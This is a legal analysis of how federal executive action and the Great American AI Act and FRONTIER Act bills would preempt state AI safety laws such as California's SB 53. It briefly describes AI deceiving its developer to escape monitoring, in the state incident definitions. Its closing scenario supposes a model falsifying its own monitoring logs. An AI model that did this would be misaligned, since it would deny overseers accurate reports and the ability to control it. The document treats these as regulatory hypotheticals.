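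The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits to Californians. They lost on this point too, but only 5–4. Six justices thought courts may still weigh burdens against benefits in some cases, while the other three thought judges had no sensible way to compare a cost to farmers with a moral benefit to consumers. A judge in an AI case would have similar trouble comparing a developer's compliance costs with a reduced risk of a serious accident.

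After *Ross*, a state is fairly safe from a challenge based on interstate commerce if it applies the same rule to every developer that offers a model to its residents. It would be more vulnerable if it tried to govern a Texas developer's dealings with customers in Ohio, or favored its own companies. The difficulty of bringing such a challenge may be why the Justice Department relied on equal protection in Colorado instead.

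Congress could remove the interstate commerce objection, because it can authorize states to burden commerce in ways that would otherwise be unconstitutional. But courts require that authorization to be very clear, and a carve-out that only exempts state law from preemption might not be enough. Congress cannot similarly excuse a state from the First Amendment or the Equal Protection Clause.

### The missing list and the broadband money

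The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for both the list of onerous state laws and the notice on broadband funding, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It had published neither by June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted, and neither appears to have come out since.

The order's funding threat applies to "non-deployment funds", the BEAD money left after a state has paid for its new networks. According to an update that S&P Global cited in March, the program had approved 50 of 56 state and territorial plans, and deployment would use roughly $21 billion of the $42.45 billion. That leaves about half the money, which could depend on a list that does not yet exist.

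If Commerce imposes the condition, states can object that Congress never authorized it, as van Schewick urged California to argue about the program's condition on net neutrality. The link between the condition and the program's purpose is at least as weak here, since a state's rules on AI hiring tools have little to do with running fiber to rural homes. The order addresses this objection by denying money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and by requiring Commerce to explain how varying AI laws threaten broadband projects.

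Section 5(b), on other grants, is broader because agencies may consider conditions that cover any state AI law in conflict with the order's policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it. A state that already has such a law could promise not to enforce it while receiving the grant. This section also has no exemption for child safety.

A threat to withhold money can influence states even without a court ruling, as it did when California's legislators dropped their broadband price cap. A state may be just as cautious about an AI bill if it doesn't know whether the bill will cost it broadband money.

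### The FTC's theory that state law compels deception

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. The federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices does not expressly preempt state law, so the FTC relies on conflict preemption. In a passage quoted by Reed Smith, the FTC reasons that a state law "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban if the state law forces an AI company to deceive its customers.

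Few people would dispute that principle, but the claim that state laws against discrimination require deception is disputed. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the argument for it. AI companies lead customers to expect that a system will pursue the customer's objectives as accurately as it can. A company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward something else, such as an ideological goal. A state law that makes companies liable for disparate impact gives them a reason to steer this way, and complying with state law does not excuse the deception. Ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's invented facts, do not count as steering.

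The FTC's main example is Colorado. The state had already repealed its rules by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC also criticizes the revised law in its proposal. It is concerned that developers could still be liable for discriminatory results that their customers cause.

The best answer to this theory is in the proposal itself, under which a company can avoid deceiving anyone by accurately disclosing what its model aims to do. The developer of the hiring tool could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling employers that it had adjusted the scoring of employment gaps to comply with state law. The agency insists that such disclosures be prominent, and a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough, but a company can still comply. A state law would conflict with the FTC's position only if it forbade the disclosure, or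 ordered a model to give false answers and conceal that they were false.

The FTC could argue instead that state laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to federal policy because they make hidden steering more likely. To accept that argument, a court would have to find a federal policy of accuracy in a general ban on deception. It would also need a definition of accuracy, which is hard to give for a hiring tool. Whether the tool should count a gap in employment against an applicant depends partly on what the employer wants, not only on facts that the model can get right or wrong.

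A policy statement also does not bind courts. Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what the ban on deception covers, and in *Wyeth* the Supreme Court gave no weight to an agency's preamble on preemption. In *Durnell*, the EPA's label approvals displaced state law because a statute gave that effect to requirements imposed under it. The proposed statement imposes no such requirement. It may still worry companies, because the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that adjusted its model to satisfy a state. The public comment period closed on July 31.

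### The FCC's two routes

On September 30, 2025, before the executive order, the FCC asked whether state and local AI laws might "effectively" prohibit telecommunications service, which would let it preempt them under section 253. In a parallel notice on wireless service, it asked the public for legal theories supporting its authority to preempt such laws. Commissioner Anna Gomez called that authority "dubious at best", according to Regulatory Oversight.

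The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave the FCC the example of AI that manages networks and repairs faults, and INCOMPAS, another business group, mentioned spam detection, call routing and customer service. Section 253 could conceivably apply to a state law that kept a phone company from using AI to route calls, because such a law might hinder telephone service. But that law would be unusual and would have little in common with a rule on hiring tools or chatbots.

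Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia filed reply comments with the FCC on December 17, six days after Trump signed the order. In Arizona, California and other states' *Reply Comments* (2025), they argued that AI is software that *uses* telecommunications and is an information service under the Communications Act. They cited *Mozilla* for the rule that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it cannot regulate. They also objected that the FCC had not defined AI. Under a broad definition, they wrote, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief with citations invented by a chatbot.

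The attorneys general did not want to depend on section 253's exemption for public safety and consumer protection. They argued that relying on it would put the burden on states to justify their laws, and that states have legitimate reasons to regulate AI that the exemption does not cover. This is a sensible way to litigate, because a state that begins by claiming the exemption partly concedes that the preemption clause applies.

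The second route is section 6 of the order, under which the FCC would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This could matter more for AI safety, since many state safety rules mostly require reporting and disclosure. The FCC need not begin until 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. To adopt a standard, it would need authority from Congress to regulate AI developers. The attorneys general's objection would apply at least as strongly here, because a developer that publishes a safety report is not providing telecommunications service.

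### The March 2026 framework

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework in March 2026, which Axios described as a four-page list of priorities. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens but to spare several kinds of state law. Two of these, local zoning of AI infrastructure and rules on a state's own use of AI, resemble items in section 8(b).

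Section 8(b) covers state *AI* laws relating to child safety, which would include a law written specifically for chatbots. The framework would instead preserve generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when someone uses AI to break them. A state could therefore prosecute a person who used AI to generate such material, but it would be less sure of keeping a rule requiring chatbot companies to verify ages or limit how long children use their products, because that rule singles out AI.

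The framework would also preserve generally applicable consumer protection and anti-fraud laws, which section 8(b) of the order does not mention and could have exempted only under "other topics".

The framework also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. State rules on how companies test and secure their most capable models regulate development, and section 8(b) does not name them either. Minnesota's law makes a developer liable for images its users create, so it could conflict with the second restriction even if a court accepts it as a child safety law. Neither restriction takes effect unless Congress enacts it, and Congress may word it differently.

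## AI bills in Congress and the wording of their exemptions

The main proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have become narrower since 2025. A moratorium proposed that year would have stopped states from enforcing almost any regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, covered only the development of AI models. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, lists three subjects that mostly concern catastrophic risk, but it has no sunset clause and would displace state rules before the main federal ones take effect. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

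| Proposal | What states could not regulate | Main exemptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems | Laws that make AI easier to adopt; some requirements of generally applicable laws | Ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 121 | The development of AI models | Generally applicable laws; common law remedies; rules on deployment and use | Three years |
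| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports | Generally applicable laws; rules on deployers and users; protection of minors; states' own use of AI | No end date |

### The 2025 moratorium

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, which opposed the moratorium, reproduces one version of the clause. That version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A requirement under a generally applicable law could have survived only if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems "that provide comparable functions".

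The paper argues that this exception would not have saved any state laws, because AI usually replaces a person, not another machine. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumor that a radiologist would have seen, and the patient sues under the state's malpractice law. The clause requires the court to compare the AI with other "models and systems", which do not include radiologists. The court might instead compare it with older software that reads scans, but the moratorium defined AI so broadly that this software would probably count as AI too.

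"Total immunity" is an overstatement, because courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. The First Circuit relied on that principle when it ruled for Maine in *Frey*. But the clause listed civil liability among the requirements it would displace, so companies would have had a serious argument against ordinary lawsuits. The drafters also joined the exemptions with "and", so under a literal reading, a malpractice law would have been exempt only if its main purpose was also to make AI easier to deploy.

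Supporters cut the moratorium from ten years to five as a compromise, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. That margin overstates opposition to preemption in general, because the 99 included senators who wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws in some form.

### What "generally applicable" means

Later bills kept an exemption for generally applicable laws but dropped the test of comparable functions. The phrase "generally applicable" still has no settled meaning for AI, as Bullock (2025) explains in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. A law that imposes duties only on AI companies is clearly not generally applicable. Beyond that, experts disagree, and the institute found no court decisions that do much to clarify the question.

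Bullock gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 as an example of a hard case. The act forbids reproducing an artist's voice without permission, whatever technology is used. Its text does not single out AI, but legislators passed it because AI had made convincing imitations possible. A court that looks only at the text would exempt the act, but one that considers the legislature's purpose might not.

A law can also burden AI far more than anything else without anyone intending it. For example, an old state law might require lenders to explain exactly why they rejected an applicant. A loan officer can do this easily, but a lender whose AI model weighs thousands of factors may find it almost impossible. If "generally applicable" depends on a law's effects, that lender could argue that the law no longer qualifies.

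Judging a state law by its text is the most workable of these approaches because a court can do it without guessing at motives or measuring burdens. Congress could require this approach by exempting any law that does not impose different duties on AI than on other technologies or people, but the 2026 bills don't do this.

### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, with four other members from both parties. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over the idea of a three-year preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

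The draft would set federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have to report serious incidents and disclose how they assess risks. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework and hire federally licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

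The strongest argument for this exchange is that a federal agency could make such duties more demanding. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with a brief and general one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

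Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Continue in effect" extends the ban to existing laws, and "any" extends it to laws about small models as well as frontier ones.

The draft defines development as a developer's work on a model before deploying it. This includes training the model, changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A model is deployed once someone makes it available to use, copy or combine with other software.

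Three exemptions follow. The first preserves laws "of general applicability" and any remedy under state common law. The second preserves laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including offering and using products built on it. The third lets state officials use the powers the act gives them, such as the power to sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

The common law exemption is more direct than the one in the 1966 car safety statute, which says only that compliance does not exempt a company from liability. But the AI bill's exemption begins "Nothing in this section", so it does not limit the act's other sections. One of those makes licensed auditors immune from state lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they assessed. If a model carried out a disastrous cyberattack after a careless audit, the victims could sue the developer, but their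 only claim against the auditor would be a federal one for death or serious injury, which requires clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. California's SB 1 had a similar problem.

### Where development ends and deployment begins

Commentators generally agree that section 121 would displace the safety laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. They disagree about whether it would also displace the many other state laws that affect how companies build AI.

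Bullock thinks the clause is sweeping. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which he places between the airline statute's "related to" and the CAN-SPAM Act's "expressly regulates" in breadth. He expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. On this view, a state could not avoid section 121 by writing a rule about chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

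The newsletter Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that the clause is "extremely narrow" and that Bullock overlooked the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of learned weights, distinct from the systems and products companies build with it. Few companies train cutting-edge models, but many build applications on them. Most state AI laws cover those applications, so the deployment exemption would protect those laws.

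Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act illustrates the disagreement. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who offers a conversational AI service to the public. They must make certain disclosures, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and provide safety measures for minors. Bullock lists it among the laws that section 121 might preempt, because companies may realistically be able to comply only by changing how they train or fine-tune a model. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model.)

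A tutoring company that builds a chatbot on a licensed model can add a filter that recognizes a suicidal message, stops the model's reply and displays a crisis line. It can also add parental controls and a notice that the tutor is a machine. None of this changes the model's weights. Idaho's law also provides that a model's developer is not liable when another company that operates a chatbot breaks the law. For both reasons, Idaho's law would probably survive section 121.

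A stricter law would be harder to classify. If a state made companies liable whenever a chatbot encourages self-harm, filters might not be reliable enough, and a company might have to retrain its model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that published Haykel's paper, argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* that retraining is the only way to comply with many state rules on children's safety. ARI concludes that the exemption for deployment would protect much less than it seems to.

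The text favors the state even in this case. The exemption covers laws on the "offering, or use" of any product derived from a model, and doesn't require that companies be able to comply without retraining. The meat statute in *Harris*, which Bullock admits was broader, had no similar exemption for sales. A court could still use *Harris* against a law that is presented as chatbot regulation but dictates what data developers may train on.

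But "extremely narrow" is an overstatement, because the draft counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer of the new one. If the tutoring company fine-tuned its model on old homework questions, a state could not specifically regulate how it did so, even though the company is not a frontier developer. The newsletter concedes that section 121 might also reach a California law requiring developers to document their training data, and some of the state's privacy regulations.

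Bullock was more concerned about laws that states have not yet passed. If Congress had enacted the draft in 2026, its three-year period would have covered most of the legislative sessions from 2027 to 2029. He expects more capable models to make stronger state laws politically possible during those sessions.

### Temporary bans that became permanent

Section 121 would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Congress has put expiration dates on preemption before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from taxing internet access for three years, partly to let a young industry grow, but allowed states that already taxed access to continue.

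Congress renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in February 2016. The same law ended the exemption for existing taxes on June 30, 2020, so Texas, Ohio and a few other states had to stop taxing internet access. Their exemption had lasted more than twenty years only because Congress kept renewing it.

Congress also made the credit reporting preemptions permanent shortly before they were due to expire. In both cases, companies had years to organize their business around a national rule and could warn Congress that ending it would be disruptive. Ending the tax ban would also have looked like a tax increase, which few members wanted to vote for.

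Two examples are too few to predict what would happen to an AI law, and section 121 differs from them because the draft's system of licensed audits would expire on the same day. Members who wanted to keep the audits could therefore bargain with members who wanted to keep the preemption. If they failed to agree, the states would regain their authority but the federal audits would end. A state could prepare by passing a law that takes effect when section 121 expires, although the word "establish" might bar it from even enacting such a law before then.

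### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill dropped section 121's ban on regulating development in favor of a list of subjects. Under section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on these subjects:

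- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks
- audits and other outside checks on that work
- reports to governments about safety and security incidents

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

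The word "new" is the clause's least clear term, because section 9 doesn't specify what an obligation must be newer than or different from. If it means "enacted after this act", California could keep enforcing the safety law it already has. If it means "not already in this act", a state could enforce a duty identical to a federal one, as the Ninth Circuit allowed under COPPA. The sponsors intended neither result. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, the clause is aimed at existing laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A court might give that summary some weight even though it isn't part of the bill, but deleting "new" would settle the question.

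The third subject is also broader than the others. The first two mention catastrophic risk, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with catastrophic harm as only one example. If a state required makers of diagnostic AI to report errors that injure patients, a company could argue that the requirement is preempted because these errors are safety incidents. The state would answer that the heading refers to "frontier AI" and that the other examples, such as stolen model weights, are much more serious than a single misdiagnosis. The company's reading fits the bill's wording, although the state's fits its purpose better. ARI warned of this problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

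Section 9 has four exemptions. The first preserves generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". That condition could exclude Tennessee's ELVIS Act from the exemption, because a court might decide whether a law "targets" developers by considering whom the legislature had in mind.

The second exemption preserves rules for deployers and users of AI, including consumer protection and civil rights laws, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers about training, evaluating or releasing a model. A state could bar employers from using a biased hiring tool, but it could not rely on this exemption to make the developer test the tool for bias. But it might not need the exemption to require that testing, because bias testing is not on the list of preempted subjects.

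The third exemption protects laws on harm to minors, and the fourth protects rules on a state's own use of AI. Both resemble items in section 8(b) of the executive order, but they would bind courts and agencies if Congress enacted them. The exemption for minors has no condition about developers, so it is stronger than the second exemption. If a state required chatbot developers to report suicide attempts linked to their products, the exemption for minors would protect the rule for users under 18. For adults, the state would have to establish that such attempts count as safety incidents.

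Unlike section 121, section 9 doesn't mention common law. An ordinary negligence suit should qualify as generally applicable law. But if a jury found a developer negligent for skipping an outside audit that federal law did not require, the developer could argue that the verdict imposes a new obligation on one of the preempted subjects. The developer could also raise a conflict defense like Honda's in *Geier*. Restoring the draft's language on common law remedies would address the first argument, and a clause ruling out conflict preemption of tort suits would address the second.

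States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could request developers' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The suit would have to pause if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation. This resembles banking after *Cuomo*, where states can sue but have less law of their own to enforce.

### Preemption before federal oversight

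Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws as soon as the act took effect, because the act does not delay that section. The federal duties would take longer to apply. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors. Large frontier developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and undergo a first audit.

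If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California would lose the power that day to require a developer to publish a safety framework. The federal regulations would be due in late August, and the developer's federal framework in March 2028. Until then, the developer would probably leave its existing framework online, but it could weaken that framework without violating any state or federal requirement to have one. ARI expects the market for independent auditors to take years to develop, so the federal audits could be weak even after they begin.

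The sponsors could fix this by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty begins. A deadline in the statute would not be enough, because agencies miss deadlines, as the Commerce Department did with its list of onerous state AI laws.

A second gap would not close with time. The duty to have a framework and an annual audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A company that trained a frontier model but had spent only $800 million would have to publish a report on the model, not a framework. States could not require one either, because section 9 protects developers of every size. The department could raise the spending and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so the number of companies in this position could grow.

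A developer in either gap could cite an act of Congress that displaced the state law, which the FCC could not do in the broadband cases. Section 9 also has no sunset, so the states would need a new act of Congress to regain their authority.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that would turn the FRONTIER Act into a floor. A state could then keep its own rules while the Commerce Department wrote the federal ones, and could require an audit where federal law did not, which would answer most of the objections to section 9. But the industry would lose much of what the bill offered. When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that it would create "a uniform national standard" and prevent a patchwork of state rules.

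A floor would still need careful wording. A state deadline that gives developers less time to report an incident is plainly stricter than the federal one, but a state rule that requires a different testing method may be neither stricter nor weaker, and a developer could argue that it contradicts the federal rule.

A separate House effort, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can state a policy on preemption, but whether a particular state law survives would depend on the bill's exact wording.

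Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating their own AI bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" meant only safety rules for frontier developers or also rules on chatbots and hiring tools.

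Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes in December, it will expire with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee's agenda. The change in control improves the chances of a federal floor that states could exceed, or at least of broader exemptions. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, could veto a bill that leaves them in force.

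## Which state AI safety rules would plausibly survive

Five questions from the earlier cases help predict whether a state AI law would survive preemption:

1. Does the carve-out protect the law's subject, or only laws with a certain label, such as "generally applicable"?
2. Does the carve-out also rule out conflict preemption?
3. Does a federal agency have real authority over the subject?
4. Who may enforce the state law?
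5. Can Congress or an agency easily withdraw the exemption?

By these tests, state rules on children's chatbots, government purchasing and data center sites would probably survive either of the two House proposals of 2026. State laws on catastrophic risk probably would not survive, because both proposals would replace them with federal rules. Neither proposal is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

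### What the frontier safety laws require

California's law came first and has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

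New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and copy most of these duties. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
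| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Regular filing on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

All three states define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. None of the three laws would require a report if hackers stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them.

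All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face these penalties if they don't. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

### The other state rules

AB 2013, an older California law summarized in SB 53's official digest, requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system before making it available to Californians. California's SB 942 of 2024 requires companies with widely used image, video or audio generators to put a hidden marker in their outputs and to offer a free tool that detects it.

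Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated tools that make or materially influence important decisions about people. It drops the original law's duty of care and annual impact assessments, but developers and the companies that use their tools must still make disclosures and keep records (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Consumers can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider an unfavorable decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must first give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The law also voids contract terms that make one company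 pay for another's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026).

California's SB 243 of 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

A state can set conditions on the AI it buys, for example by asking vendors for safety test results. Courts usually treat such conditions as a customer's choice rather than regulation. But in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them.

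Negligence suits depend on whether a company took reasonable care, and product liability suits depend on whether it sold a defective product. Neither requires an AI statute. The New York and Illinois frontier laws give victims no new right to sue, but all three frontier laws preserve existing remedies. A victim could therefore sue for negligence and cite the developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

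Rules on where companies may build data centers are mostly ordinary zoning, such as limits on noise and water use.

### Verdicts under four scenarios

The table compares four scenarios. In the first, Congress passes nothing. In the second, it bars states from regulating model development, as section 121 of the draft Great American AI Act would. In the third, it passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced. In the fourth, it sets minimum safety duties for frontier developers and lets states add to them. Confidence levels are in parentheses.

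| State rule | No federal statute | Development ban | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Survives (medium) | Falls (high) | Falls (high) | Survives (high) | Both House proposals would replace them |
| Incident reporting | Survives (high) | Partly falls (low) | Falls (high) | Survives (high) | Some incidents happen after release |
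| Illinois's outside audits | Survives (medium) | Falls (high) | Falls (high) | Survives (medium) | Audits are on the FRONTIER Act's list |
| Whistleblower protections | Survives (high) | Survives (low) | Survives (medium) | Survives (high) | They regulate employment |
| Training-data disclosure (AB 2013) | Survives (medium) | Falls (medium) | Survives (medium) | Survives (high) | It is about development but not catastrophic risk |
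| Watermarking (SB 942) | Survives (medium) | Survives (medium) | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | It is about a released product's output |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Survives (medium) | Mostly survives (medium) | Survives (medium) | Survives (high) | It is mainly about using AI for decisions |
| Chatbot rules for minors | Survives (medium) | Survives (medium) | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | The FRONTIER Act exempts the subject itself |
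| State purchasing conditions | Survives (high) | Survives (medium) | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | The state is a customer |
| Negligence and product liability suits | Survive (high) | Survive (high) | Survive (medium) | Survive (high) | The FRONTIER Act does not mention common law |
| Data center siting | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | Zoning does not regulate models |

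If Congress passes no preemption law, a company challenging a state AI safety law would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments, because no agency has clear authority over AI developers. As of July 2026, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's frontier AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The firm thinks Illinois's law may be more exposed to a challenge because it requires audits. An audit costs more than a report, but that alone doesn't make the requirement unconstitutional, so the added risk is probably more political than legal.

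A ban on state regulation of AI development would affect state laws according to the stage they regulate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) predicts that rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots will survive. AB 2013 is more at risk because, although a company must post the required documentation when it releases a system, the documentation describes how the company developed the system.

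AB 2013 would have a better chance of surviving under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's list of preempted subjects includes disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, and most questions about training data, such as whether it included copyrighted books, do not.

Whistleblower protections could also survive the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption list covers disclosures and incident reports that a *developer* makes, and an engineer who warns the attorney general isn't the developer. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no federal whistleblower protection that could replace the states'. The Great American AI Act draft does contain one, so under a ban on state regulation of AI development, a company could more easily argue that Congress had dealt with the subject.

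The ownership filings in New York and Illinois are harder to judge. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal registry much like theirs, and its list of preempted state requirements includes "registration" requirements that relate to catastrophic risk. A company would argue that the Act preempts the filing because it is a condition of developing a frontier model. The state would answer that a list of shareholders doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

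Even a state law outside the FRONTIER Act's list could face a conflict preemption claim, because the act does not rule one out. The act would also give the Commerce Department authority over frontier developers. If the department later issued a rule that deliberately balanced competing goals, a company could argue that the state law upsets that balance, as the airbag suit in *Geier* did.

### SB 53's incident reports in each scenario

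Suppose that on June 7, 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that a model its engineers use internally has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The company has not released the model, and nobody is hurt or in immediate danger. The deception happened outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, so it is a critical safety incident under SB 53.

If there is no federal statute, the company must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by June 22. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It is exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. If the company doesn't report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

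A constitutional challenge would be hard to win, since a confidential report of facts to a regulator is easier to defend than a forced public statement. The company would have a better argument if it were based in Texas and had used the model only there. SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models with a link to California, so the company could argue that the state was regulating conduct entirely outside its borders. New York avoided this problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

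**A ban on regulating development.** The company would argue that the model was still in development because nobody outside the company could use it. California would reply that SB 53 requires the company to report what went wrong, not to develop models in a particular way. The company would probably win, because the reporting duty applies only to AI developers and, in this case, to an event before release. If the model had already been released, the draft's exemption for activities after deployment would give California the better argument. SB 53's severability clause covers each "application" of the law, so a court could strike down the duty for unreleased models and keep it for released ones.

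The federal rules in the Great American AI Act draft might not fill the gap. They would require incident reports within 15 days, as SB 53 does, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of an incident leaves out a model deceiving its developer. Unless the falsified logs also counted as a loss of control, the company might not have to report them to any government. SB 53 would remain in California's statutes because it provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted". California could enforce it again if the ban expired after three years.

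**The FRONTIER Act.** SB 53's reporting duty would almost certainly fall, because incident reporting is on the act's list.

If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could no longer demand the report in June. The federal duty is stricter than California's, with a deadline of 72 hours. But the developer must report through a system that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to build, until August 28. If the department took the full 180 days, the developer would not have to report the falsified logs to any government in June. The bill's separate duty to notify law enforcement within 24 hours would not apply, because the incident posed no imminent risk of death or serious injury.

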